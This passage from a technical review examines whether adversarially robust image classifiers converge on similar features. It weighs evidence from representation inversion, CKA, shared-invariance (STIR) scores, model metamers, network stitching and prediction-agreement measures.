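The remaining 0.33 arises by chance because there are so few images. The score would be the same if the lemur were in the third image instead of the first, because CKA squares the correlation and so ignores its sign. Over thousands of images in which tails appear independently of ears, the score would fall to nearly zero, as it should for two neurons that detect different things.

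### Inverting an image

Nobody can make such images by hand for a real network, because that would require knowing which features the network uses. Jones and colleagues instead used the network itself to make them, with a technique called representation inversion. Jones credits the technique to 2019 work by Ilyas and others, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had inverted representations as early as 2014. The procedure compares networks A and B as follows.

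1. Draw a target image $t$ at random, and a seed image $s$ from a different class.
2. Run the target through network A and record the activations $r_A(t)$ of its penultimate layer.
3. Run the seed through A and compute how far its activations are from the target's, relative to the size of the target's:

$$\frac{\|r_A(s) - r_A(t)\|_2}{\|r_A(t)\|_2}$$

4. Work out how this distance would respond to a small change in every pixel value, and move all the values slightly in the direction that reduces it. The weights of A stay fixed.
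5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the image with the smallest distance. This is the inverted image.
6. Do the same for many other pairs of seeds and targets. Then run all the inverted images through both A and B, and compute CKA from the two sets of activations.

Steps 3 to 5 resemble the attack used in adversarial training, but they have a different aim and no effective limit on the size of the change. Jones's published code, which uses the paper's settings, runs 2,000 iterations. Each moves the image by at most 1/8 in Euclidean distance, so the total change can reach 250, more than eighty times the largest ε in the ImageNet comparisons. The code's nominal limit of 1,000 has no effect, because two images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 can never be more than 388 apart.

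In Jones's example, the target is a cat and the seed is a toucan. If network A has only the ear neuron, adding cat ears to the toucan brings A's activations closer to those for the cat, while adding a tail doesn't change them. The search therefore produces a toucan with cat ears, which activates A's ear neuron but not network B's tail neuron. Starting with network B would produce a toucan with a cat's tail.

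The seed has to come from another class because a second cat would already have ears and a tail. The search would change very little and both neurons would fire, which is the original problem. If the seed is a toucan, a bus or a teapot, anything the search leaves unchanged is unrelated to the target.

This rule has a small side effect. If a dataset had only two classes, cats and buses, every bus target would get a cat as its seed. The search would remove the cat's ears but leave its tail, so tails would appear in exactly those images that have no ears. The correlation would be −1 and CKA would again be 1. With $K$ equally common classes, and tails on cats alone, the correlation is $-1/(K-1)$. This adds about 0.01 to the score for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and practically nothing for ImageNet.

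It also matters that the search starts at the seed and moves in small steps. Many images, including the target itself, give the same activations as the target. A search that ended at the target would copy everything in it, including the tail. Gradient descent normally finds a match much closer to the seed, which is why Jones calls the local search critical.

Klabunde and colleagues used the same procedure in 2025, with 10,000 pairs of seeds and targets for each ImageNet network. They call the result mechanistic similarity because it is meant to compare how networks arrive at their representations. They describe modifying each seed in three steps and keeping the best result, which may differ from what Jones did. Three steps of the length in Jones's code would cover a distance of at most 0.375, too little to notice in an image of this size. Some of the examples Klabunde and colleagues published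 changed visibly, so either their steps were much longer or they use "step" to mean something else.

### Results for standard and robust networks

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average CKA between pairs of networks was 0.67 on ordinary validation photographs but much lower on inverted images, where they describe it as "quite low." CKA is biased upward for wide layers, but this can't explain the drop because it would raise both scores. They attribute much of the 0.67 to features that merely occur together in photographs.

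The 2022 study then examined adversarially trained networks and unexpectedly found that the more robust a network was, the more similar it was to networks of other architectures. According to Jones, this held however robust the other network was, so similarity to standard networks of other architectures also increased with robustness.

The method gives each pair of networks two scores, one on images inverted through A and one on images inverted through B, which can differ. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* reports that the overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric across many architectures, and concludes that their representations are "highly entangled." A natural reading is that standard networks use most of the features that robust networks use and many others, including the faint patterns that Ilyas and others had called non-robust features.

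The study seems to count against the original universality hypothesis and in favour of a narrower version for adversarially robust networks. Standard networks were less alike than they had appeared when compared using CKA on photographs. Robust networks were more similar to each other than the results for standard networks gave reason to expect.

### The modified hypothesis

Jones's modified universality hypothesis is that "diverse architectures will converge on a similar set of learned features" under "sufficient constraints," such as a robustness requirement. The paper calls robust training a strong prior constraint on the functions that modern architectures can learn. A prior here is anything that narrows the range of solutions before the network learns from the data.

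The hypothesis is hard to refute because the word "sufficient" doesn't specify how much robustness is enough. If two robust networks have different representations, a defender can always say that the constraint was too weak. But the hypothesis also predicts that similarity should rise with ε, and this prediction doesn't need a threshold.

The hypothesis would also be true but uninteresting if ε were so large that an attacker could turn any photograph into any other. No network could then do better than give the same answer every time, and all of them would converge on that. So the claim is worth testing only while robust networks can still classify. They can at the highest ε in the ImageNet comparisons, though less accurately. The table of networks that Klabunde and colleagues used lists a ResNet-50 with 75.8% accuracy after standard training and 62.8% at an ε of 3.

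Jones wrote that, if the hypothesis is right, interpretability researchers might learn something about every other network by studying one robust network, and perhaps come closer to understanding robustness itself. He also saw a connection to research comparing representations in networks and brains.

The modified hypothesis alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it covers only robust networks. Most networks in use are standard ones, and what a researcher learns from a robust network applies to them only if they contain the same features. The evidence that they do is the overlap between robust and standard networks. But if standard networks also use many features that robust ones don't, a study of a robust network would miss those features, which may be what makes standard networks so easy to fool.

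### What do the inverted images contain?

All of this depends on whether an inverted image contains the features that the network uses, which one can check by looking at the images. Klabunde and colleagues show examples for two convolutional designs, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, with a fish as the target. The images inverted through the standard networks look almost exactly like the seed. Those inverted through the robust networks have recognizable fins and fish-like texture, but not the dark background of the target photograph. The method is supposed to leave out the background, because a robust network that relies on fins and texture doesn't need it.

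This difference was known before the 2022 study. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained standard and robust ResNet-50 networks and inverted both by the same basic method. With a standard network, they could easily change a photograph so that it produced nearly the same activations as an unrelated target photograph but still looked like the original to a person. With a robust network, the changed image came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class the network had never been trained on.

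Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the image could change from its starting point. A small change brought a standard network's activations close to the target's, but a robust network required a change much larger than the ε used in its training. The researchers therefore argue that the resemblance isn't just due to the network's insensitivity to changes smaller than ε. They suggest that two images may need to be similar in meaning for a robust network to represent them similarly.

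The pictures don't fit well with the above interpretation of the asymmetric overlap. If standard networks used everything that robust networks use and more, an image inverted through a standard network should contain the fins, the texture and much other fish-like detail. It should resemble the target at least as much as the robust version does, but it looks like the seed instead.

The likely reason is that the search doesn't have to transfer every feature that a network uses. It only has to match the activations, and it does so mostly through whatever pixel changes have the largest effect. Suppose that a neuron in a standard network has the activation

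$$a = u + 10v$$

where $u$ is how much of a pair of cat ears the image contains, $v$ is the strength of some faint pattern, and adding one unit of either takes the same amount of change to the pixels. A photograph of a cat has $u = 1$ and $v = 0.1$. The ears and the pattern contribute 1 each, and the activation is 2. The toucan has neither.

Gradient descent changes $v$ ten times as fast as $u$, because $v$ has ten times the effect. It reaches an activation of 2 when $u \approx 0.02$ and $v \approx 0.20$. The inverted image then contains the faint pattern at twice its usual strength and 2% of a pair of ears. A second network that detects only ears would respond almost exactly as it does to an ordinary toucan, and the differences between seeds would be much larger than its small response to the ears. CKA would be low, even though ears account for half of the first neuron's activation on real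 cats.

If the search adds a feature, the network responds to that feature, but the network may also use features that the search doesn't add. The low scores for standard networks show a real difference, in that one network treats an image as a cat while another treats it as a toucan. They don't show that the two networks rely on different features when they classify a photograph of a cat.

By the same reasoning, some asymmetry between robust and standard networks is inevitable. An image inverted through a standard network can differ very little from its seed, and adversarial training makes a robust network less sensitive to small changes. The robust network will therefore respond mostly to the seed, whatever features the two networks share.

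### Would any network recognize them?

The scores for robust networks have the opposite problem. An image with visible fins may produce fish-like activations in almost any competent classifier. If so, the score will rise with robustness because the images are easier to recognize, even if the networks' features are no more alike.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) offers fairly direct evidence on this. The study used standard and robust versions of two vision models, a convolutional CLIP and DINO, a transformer that learns from images without labels. It reconstructed 100 photographs by inverting each model, then used every model to rate how similar the reconstructions were to the originals.

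Models generally rated their own reconstructions highest. But both the standard and the robust DINO rated reconstructions from robust versions of CLIP above those from the standard version. The same was true when CLIP models rated reconstructions made with DINO. A person looking at the standard models' reconstructions would see only noise.

The preference for robust reconstructions appeared even though a standard DINO model and a robust CLIP model differ in architecture, training objective and level of robustness, which gives little reason to expect a special match between them. The result looks much like the finding that robust networks become more similar to every other network.

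In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), the search for metamers started from random noise instead of a photograph. A metamer is an image that a network represents in the same way as a different image. Feather and colleagues counted a match as successful only if the two images' activations were much closer than those of random pairs of photographs and the network predicted the same class for both. The late-layer metamers of standard networks met these criteria, but people could still hardly recognize any of them, so the poor recognition was not just the result of a failed search.

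People recognized a network's metamers about as well as other networks did. This suggests that whether an image is recognizable depends mainly on the network that made it, and much less on which network or person is tested on it. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances that neither people nor other networks share. This supports the low scores Jones and colleagues found for standard networks, at least as a finding about invariances.

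The evidence for robust networks has two possible explanations. Adversarial training may remove these peculiarities and leave only features that nearly every network uses, which would be a form of universality. Or it may force the search to put so much of the target into the inverted image that any network can respond to some feature in it. If the fish's fins and scales are both visible again, one network may respond to the fins and another to the scales. As the inverted image gets closer to the target, mechanistic similarity gets closer to ordinary similarity, which can't show whether the networks use the same features.

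Comparing how much the score rises with different second networks could help separate these explanations. If robust networks converge on one another, the score on a robust network's images should increase more when the second network is also robust than when it is standard. If the images have only become easier to recognize, the score should increase about equally in both cases. Another check would be to blend visible parts of the target into the seed without using a network, and see whether those images score as high. Ordinary photographs don't require inversion, and on these, Klabunde and colleagues found that similarity rose with robustness for ImageNet but not consistently for two other datasets.

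Robustness alone doesn't determine how recognizable the images are, either. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a model's robustness and how well people recognized its metamers, but most of that correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Training with random changes of the same size didn't make the metamers more recognizable the way adversarial training did. If recognizability doesn't rise steadily with robustness, it is less likely to explain a steady rise in similarity. However, those 25 models differed in more than ε, so this only weakly supports Jones and colleagues.

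### Other ways to invert a network

Since many images match the target's activations, a different search can find different ones. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, studied how much this matters. They compared networks with people instead of with each other, but their inversions minimized the same relative distance that Jones and colleagues used, with an optional extra term:

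$$\frac{\|r(t) - r(x)\|_2}{\|r(t)\|_2} + \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$, called a regularizer, steers the search toward some images over others, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nanda and colleagues tried three versions. The first had no regularizer, as in the 2022 study. The second favoured smooth, natural-looking images by penalizing fine detail. The third pushed the image to look different from the target while keeping its activations close to the target's.

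Each search started from random noise, and a network's score was how often the result looked more like the target than like the noise. Most of these comparisons used an automated measure of how similar two images look to people. The table gives the percentages for some of the networks. The robust ones had an ε of 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | No regularizer | Smooth images favoured | Pushed away from target |
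|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 63 | 79 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0 | 21 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust VGG-16 | 0.3 | 41 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard VGG-16 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The percentages are rough averages over four versions of the automated measure, which often disagreed widely, and they tend to be too low. When Nanda and colleagues showed people images made from the robust ResNet-50 without a regularizer, the people chose the target over the noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the automated measure in the same test. But people and the automated measure ranked the networks in a similar order.

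The standard ResNets' scores rise from 0 to 16 and 21 when the search favours smooth images, presumably because penalizing fine detail blocks some of the faint patterns that the search would otherwise use to match the activations. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues added a smoothness term for a standard AlexNet, people recognized more of its metamers, though still fewer than those of an adversarially trained network. Standard networks must therefore respond to at least some visible properties of the target that an unregularized search misses.

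The last column shows that, with enough pressure, the search nearly always found images that look nothing like the target but that even a robust network represents in much the same way. An inverted image is therefore one of many possible matches, and the fins and scales are what a particular search happened to find.

Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out the regularizer when comparing networks, because the smooth version favors images that people can interpret and the adversarial version makes nearly every network look equally bad. Jones and colleagues' choice is consistent with this advice. Nanda and colleagues also found that the starting image hardly affected their results. This doesn't conflict with Jones and colleagues' requirement that the starting image come from another class, because Nanda and colleagues tested only whether the result looked like the target, while the Jones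 test depends on what else is in the image.

The robust VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 would make a useful test case. It withstood attacks almost as well as the robust ResNet-18 (48% accuracy under attack, compared with 51%), but without a regularizer its inverted images rarely resembled the target. Other robust networks should still represent these images much as the VGG-16 does if robustness makes networks rely on the same features, but not if the rise in similarity comes from visible pieces of the target.

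## Do other tests also find robust networks more alike?

Robust networks may score high on inverted images because they rely on the same features, or only because the images are easy for any network to recognize. Other researchers have compared robust networks without matching two networks' activations on the same inverted images, and some of their results help separate these explanations.

### Shared invariance

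*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) compares networks by their invariances. A network is invariant to a change in an image if its representation stays the same. The paper's score, STIR (similarity through inverted representations), measures how far network B shares network A's invariances. Nanda also led the 2021 study of inversion and human perception.

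1. Take a set of photographs $X$.
2. Invert each photograph through network A, starting from random noise. Call the resulting images $X'$.
3. Run both $X$ and $X'$ through network B.
4. Compute linear CKA between B's two sets of activations.
5. Repeat with $k$ sets of inverted images and average the scores.

If $r_B$ stands for the activations of network B, the score is

$$\text{STIR}(B \mid A, X) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \text{CKA}\big(r_B(X),\; r_B(X')\big)$$

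Jones and colleagues had instead run the inverted images through both networks and computed $\text{CKA}(r_A(X'), r_B(X'))$. STIR uses network A only to determine the inverted images, then compares B's responses to the originals with B's responses to the inverted versions. Because it never compares A's activations with B's, B can arrange photographs quite differently from A and still score 1.

For example, suppose A distinguishes dog breeds, while B only distinguishes dogs from cats. Any image that A represents like a poodle is also represented as a dog by B, so B scores 1 on A's images. But A may represent an image like a terrier when B represents it like a poodle, so A scores lower on B's images. This is why each pair of networks has two scores.

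Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, using an ε of 1 for the robust ones. They computed the scores below from 1,000 training images and averaged them over five runs. The fourth column gives the share of inverted images that both networks assigned to the same class.

| Network that makes the inversions | Network tested | STIR | Same class | CKA on ordinary images |
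|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% | 0.97 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% | 0.94 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.51 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.41 | 14% | 0.54 |

CKA on ordinary images is slightly higher for the standard pair than for the robust pair, but STIR is much higher for the robust pair. So two standard networks can have almost identical representations of the same photographs and still be insensitive to different changes in them.

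The mixed pairs can separate the two explanations. If a robust network's inverted images were simply easier for every network to recognize, a standard network should score higher on them than on another standard network's. It scored slightly lower, at 0.51 instead of 0.56 or 0.61. A robust network scored 0.41 on a standard network's images but more than 0.9 on another robust network's. Scores were this high only when both networks were robust, which favours the view that robust networks have something in common.

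Part of the gain may arise because adversarial training makes networks insensitive to small changes. A network can score higher on STIR by not reacting, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with constant output would share all the invariances of any other network. An image that started as noise probably keeps some faint noise that network A doesn't respond to. Another robust network will barely respond to it either, but a standard network may react strongly. Insensitivity alone is not enough for a high score, as the 0.41 shows. But combined with visible traces of the target, it could produce much of the gain without any special match between two robust networks.

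Nanda and colleagues interpret the difference between 0.51 and 0.41 as a sign that standard networks have "bad" invariances that robust ones lack. To test this, they added a network with weaker adversarial training, which used one attack step instead of ten. It classified 34.6% of images correctly under attack, compared with 51.5% for the ten-step network. In every pair, the score was higher when the more robust network made the inversions. The two robust networks scored 0.93 in that direction and 0.86 in the other.

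The results of the same experiment conflict with one finding from the 2022 study by Jones and colleagues, that similarity to standard networks also rose with robustness. The standard network scored 0.52 on the weaker robust network's images and 0.51 on the stronger one's. Its CKA with other networks on ordinary images fell as their robustness increased, from 0.97 for another standard network to 0.64 for the weaker robust network and 0.56 for the stronger one. Both studies may be correct, since they used different datasets and methods, and Jones and colleagues compared different architectures. But the ImageNet result alone is not enough to support a general claim that robustness makes a network more similar to all others.

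### Other architectures, layers and datasets

The table covers networks with the same architecture, but the modified hypothesis is mainly about networks with different architectures. Nanda and colleagues also compared the penultimate layers of ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19, with two seeds each. Adversarially trained networks had high shared invariance even across architectures. The two ResNets also shared many invariances after ordinary training. Scores were higher when the inversions came from a ResNet, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that residual connections carry the widely shared invariances of early layers to later ones.

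Between two standard networks that differed only in their seed, STIR was high near the input and fell toward the output, but between two robust networks it was high and nearly constant across layers. This held for all four architectures.

Nanda and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Shared invariance again fell with depth, reaching almost zero in the last layers, which they attribute to features specific to each dataset. Adversarial training raised the scores substantially at all depths, so its effect doesn't require identical training images. As they increased the training set from 5,000 to 45,000 images, successive networks shared more invariances, though the gains levelled off. This happened both with and without adversarial training.

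### The worst case

Nanda and colleagues also searched for the least favourable of the many images that match a photograph's activations in network A, by minimizing

$$\|r_A(x') - r_A(x)\|_2 - \|r_B(x') - r_B(x)\|_2$$

This test searches for an image that network A represents like the photograph but network B represents as differently as possible. The scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 for pairs of standard networks and between 0.08 and 0.10 for pairs of robust networks.

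Nanda and colleagues reasonably set this version of STIR aside as too pessimistic for comparing networks, since it gives nearly every pair the same score. But it shows that the higher scores mean only that two robust networks agree on the images an undirected search tends to find. Each network is also insensitive to large changes that affect the other. Adversarial training doesn't rule this out, because it protects a network only against changes up to ε, and this search could make much larger ones.

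To check STIR, they measured how far a search of this kind had to move an image from the original photograph. The average distance was about 8.6 for standard pairs and between 16 and 17 for robust pairs, which they took as confirmation that robust pairs share more. The mixed pairs suggest that the distance mostly reflects how hard the second network is to disturb, not how much it shares with the first. If the distances are listed in the same order as the STIR scores, the search had to move the image 19.3 to make a robust network respond differently and only 7.4 for a standard one, although the first case has the lower STIR score.

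### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues tested whether other networks could recognize metamers, the images they had matched to one network's representation. They showed each vision network's metamers to nearly thirty others and counted how often those networks gave them the same class as the original photograph. The other networks mostly failed on metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and did no better on metamers from networks trained without labels. They did significantly better on metamers from three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks.

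Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiar invariances. If it had replaced them with new ones, other networks would have had as much trouble with the robust networks' metamers. The inference is sound but limited, because a network can classify a metamer correctly without representing it like the original image. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a standard network gave the same class as the robust one for 56% of the robust network's images, although the STIR was only 0.51.

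The same pattern appeared in speech. Feather and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network to recognize spoken words and applied adversarial training to either the sound wave or a simulation of the inner ear's response to it. Both types of adversarial training made the networks' metamers more recognizable to other networks, but training on the simulated ear response improved human recognition more. Metamers from standard speech networks already transferred better than those from standard vision networks, perhaps because all the speech networks used the same simulated ear.

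### Is robustness the constraint that matters?

If robustness itself makes networks alike, networks that became robust in different ways should also resemble each other. Adversarial training has several variants with different losses. TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered photographs and adds a penalty for how much the worst allowed change alters the network's output. MART gives more weight to photographs that the network misclassifies.

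Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of these and another with the procedure of Mądry and colleagues. The three networks had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs and under attack. Their shared invariance was mostly about 0.5, though it was higher between TRADES and the original procedure. Two networks trained by the original procedure scored above 0.9, so differences in random initialization can't explain the gap.

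The weakly trained network was much less robust than the fully trained one, yet the scores between them were 0.93 and 0.86. Networks with nearly equal robustness but different losses scored far lower. For ResNet-18, sharing a training method therefore mattered more than having similar robustness, contrary to what the modified hypothesis predicts. For VGG-16, the scores between methods were much higher, although those between MART and the original procedure were still reduced. The paper also gives two different values, 0.1 and 1, for the setting that balances accuracy against robustness in TRADES and MART, so the experiment should be repeated.

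In a related result, Feather and colleagues found that two equally robust versions of AlexNet kept different peculiarities. One version blurs its activations slightly before lowering their resolution, which prevents false patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. Both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognized the blurring network's metamers much more often than the other version's. Other networks were also better at recognizing the metamers from the blurring network's intermediate layers.

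Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers more recognizable to people. Late-layer metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets were also nearly unrecognizable.

The type of change that a network is trained to resist also matters. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained networks against five types: changes limited in Euclidean distance, changes limited in their largest single value, distortions like those of JPEG compression, striped Gabor patterns, and artificial snow. Measured by CKA, a network trained against the first type and one trained against the second were about as alike as two networks trained against the same type. Networks trained against the second type were more like the JPEG network than the Gabor or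 snow networks. The snow network was most like the Gabor one. When the attacks were weak, even networks trained against seemingly unrelated changes could be surprisingly similar.

So robust networks are most alike when they have learned to resist the same or closely related changes. This is still convergence, but it depends on the particular constraint. The phrase "sufficient constraints" in the modified hypothesis doesn't make that clear.

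### Stitching robust networks together

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, applied stitching to robust networks. They joined the front of one ResNet-18 to the end of another at each of eight positions, mainly on CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiments with larger ResNets and other datasets. The two networks in a pair always had the same architecture.

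They first trained the stitching layer for ordinary accuracy. Every combination of robust and standard networks worked at every position. However, the combined network lost most of its robustness when they placed the stitching layer in the first half, even if both parts came from robust networks. When they cut a single robust network in two and rejoined it with a small stitching layer trained on ordinary photographs, it became more accurate at nearly every position but also lost robustness. Incompatibility between the parts therefore did not explain the loss.

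Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples. This produced clear differences between the combinations.

| Front | End | Result of adversarial stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Keeps accuracy and robustness |
| Standard | Robust | Keeps some robustness if stitched very close to the input |
| Robust | Standard | Fails in the first half, but keeps robustness in the last layers |
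| Standard | Standard | Gains no meaningful robustness |

Where no good match was possible, a stitching layer trained only on adversarial examples often caused most images to be assigned to a single class. With ten equally common classes, this guarantees 10% accuracy under any attack. Adding ordinary photographs to the training data prevented most of these failures and restored much of the accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it did not restore robustness.

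The two robust networks in the main experiment were compatible even though they came from different research groups that used different training methods. A stitching layer can discard whatever the second network doesn't use, while STIR counts every difference that changes the second network's activations. This may explain why STIR scores between training methods were only moderate. Robust networks may share enough for one to use another's representations, even if they don't have the same invariances.

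### Why the last layers match so easily

A standard network's last layers could replace those of a robust network. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to clustering. Early layers depend heavily on what the images look like, but in both kinds of network the last layers mostly sort their inputs into a given number of groups. Plots of the activations showed images of the same class forming tighter clusters toward the output in both. A stitching layer then only has to map one set of clusters onto another.

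If this is right, the last layers should be interchangeable even between networks trained on different images, as long as the number of classes is the same. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers with one class for each of the ten digits. The last layers of a network trained on one dataset could replace those of a network trained on the other with little loss of accuracy. This does not show that the two networks detect the same features.

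Balogh and Jelasity located the robustness more directly by replacing a robust network's last layers with those of a standard network. Inverting the combined network still produced images that resembled the originals, perhaps even more closely than before, because the standard layers had let the detailed information through. They conclude that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, after the first simple processing but before the classes have formed clear clusters.

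Like the neural collapse described earlier, this weakens the case for studying only the penultimate layer, as Jones and colleagues did, because a match there may reflect little more than the shared task. The objection is strongest for ordinary photographs. On inverted images, activations at the penultimate layer depend on how all the earlier layers respond to an unusual input, so a difference in the middle layers can still show up there. Mixed pairs, for example, had a STIR of 0.41 to 0.51 at the penultimate layer, although stitching works well nearby. Clustering also doesn't make the activations identical, since the CKA of those pairs was only 0.54.

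### The layers of a robust network

Cianfarani and colleagues used CKA to compare layers within and between networks. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Standard networks had the blocks of similar layers described earlier, with low similarity outside them. In robust networks, the blocks almost vanished and distant layers resembled each other. The effect grew with ε, but making the network several times wider changed it little.

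Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialization. Resisting attacks is a harder task, so the network has less spare capacity and its layers differ less. A high score between two robust networks is somewhat less informative as a result, because a layer that resembles many others in its own network may also resemble many in another.

The loss of the blocks could also affect comparisons between networks, because the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found behind such blocks can lower the CKA between two networks. If adversarial training stops these images from dominating, CKA could rise even if the networks' features stay the same. This is a concern mainly for large networks. The two standard ResNet-18 networks in the STIR experiment had a CKA of 0.97, so dominant images could have lowered it very little.

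Robust and standard networks had low similarity throughout, even with identical architecture and data. When two networks of different widths were both robust or both standard, their CKA on adversarial examples made for one of them was generally high in the early layers and fell toward the output. Robustness did not obviously make networks more alike here. This is consistent with the STIR experiment, where CKA also distinguished poorly between standard pairs and robust pairs.

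In a robust Wide ResNet, the first two blocks came close to their final state within ten passes through the training data, but later layers kept changing, sometimes sharply from one pass to the next. Cianfarani and colleagues link this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones. Their robust network classified 98.2% of training images correctly under attack, but only 44.2% of test images. A similarity score at the penultimate layer may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

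### Transformers and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify images, with the speech networks as a partial exception. The small 2025 study of robust CLIP and DINO models included a transformer. No known study trains several vision transformers or language models separately to be robust and then compares their representations.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares standard CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two robust versions made by training CLIP further on adversarial examples. Measured by CKA, the first block of the robust versions resembled no layer of the standard model. The standard model's early blocks were closer to later blocks of the robust versions, roughly the third to the sixth. The paper concludes that robustness is already largely in place in the shallow layers, which fits the finding that a standard network's last layers can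 replace a robust network's. These results compare robust models with a standard one, so they don't test whether robust models converge. Even a high score between FARE and TeCoA would be weak evidence of convergence, because both began as CLIP.

The tests need changes for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SALMAN* that replacing a word with a synonym can cause a disproportionately large jump in a model's input representation. Text therefore has no direct counterpart to a small pixel perturbation ε, and one can't invert a text by adjusting its words slightly, as one adjusts brightness values in an image.

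Cheng and colleagues instead rank texts by how much a model distorts the distances between similar inputs, treating the texts with the most distortion as the least robust. They report that giving these texts more weight in further training keeps the model's representations closer to those it had before. This compares a model only with its earlier version, and two language models could each change little in training yet still differ greatly from each other.

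## Does the modified hypothesis hold for other datasets and for predictions?

Jones and colleagues studied networks trained on a single dataset, relied heavily on CKA, and compared the networks' representations but not their predicted classes. In 2025, Klabunde and colleagues repeated the test with two more datasets and three more similarity measures, and compared both representations and predictions. They confirmed that robust networks have more similar representations on ImageNet. This result did not fully hold on the other two datasets, and robust networks agreed with each other less often than standard ones did about what a photograph shows. Klabunde and colleagues presented the work at Re-Align, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025.

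Klabunde and colleagues used ImageNet with 1,000 classes (ImageNet1k), a 100-class subset of it (ImageNet100), and CIFAR-10. The ImageNet1k networks cover seven convolutional architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. The CIFAR-10 networks use the same seven with small changes, and the ImageNet100 networks use four of them. The networks were trained with ε set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the largest value was 1. Many of the ImageNet1k networks came from the public collection by Salman and colleagues, and Klabunde and colleagues trained the rest.

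The study compares two networks only if they were trained on the same dataset with the same ε. It therefore tests whether robust networks resemble one another, but not the other 2022 finding, that robust networks also resemble standard ones more. Its tables list one network for each architecture and ε, so the two networks in a pair always differ in architecture. Seven architectures give 21 pairs at each ε, and four give only six.

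### Representations on three datasets

On ordinary ImageNet1k photographs, similarity at the penultimate layer rose with ε by all four measures: CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard and topology divergence. So the 2022 result did not come only from the few large directions that dominate CKA. The trend for Jaccard stayed much the same when Klabunde and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods from 10 photographs to 100 and 500. Some of the measures gave lower absolute similarity than the 2022 study reported.

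This is the study's best evidence for the modified hypothesis. It comes from ordinary photographs, which are the same for every network, so it avoids the objection that a robust network's inverted images may be easy for any network to recognize.

On ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity had a significant rank correlation with ε. (A rank correlation measures how well the order of the pairs by similarity matches their order by ε.) The ImageNet100 result may not be strong evidence against the hypothesis, because similarity was already high, which left less room for it to rise, and a weak trend could go undetected with only six pairs at each ε. Neither explanation works for CIFAR-10, which has 21 pairs at each ε and lower scores.

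A weaker constraint can't be the reason either, because on such small images an ε of 1 allows a larger change per pixel value than an ε of 3 does on ImageNet. The shared-invariance experiment by Nanda and colleagues also found no rise in CKA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. That experiment compared networks of a single architecture, so the two studies complement each other.

It isn't clear why the dataset matters so much. ImageNet1k has more classes and more training data than ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, and larger images than CIFAR-10. Neural collapse might explain the difference. If the labels already fix most of the geometry when there are few classes, robustness would have little effect. That fits the high scores on ImageNet100, but CIFAR-10 has the fewest classes and should then have had the highest scores.

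Similarity on inverted images rose with ε for all three datasets. This result holds more generally than the others, but the inverted-image test is the hardest to interpret.

### Do robust networks make the same predictions?

Klabunde and colleagues compared predictions in two ways. Agreement is the share of the $N$ inputs for which networks $f$ and $g$ give the same class the highest score:

$$\text{Agreement}(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i) = \arg\max_c g_c(x_i)\Big]$$

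The bracket counts as 1 if the two classes are the same and as 0 if not. Agreement ignores how confident the networks are, so Klabunde and colleagues also turned each network's scores into probabilities and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a single input, let $p$ and $q$ be the two lists of class probabilities and $m$ their average. Then

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac12\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

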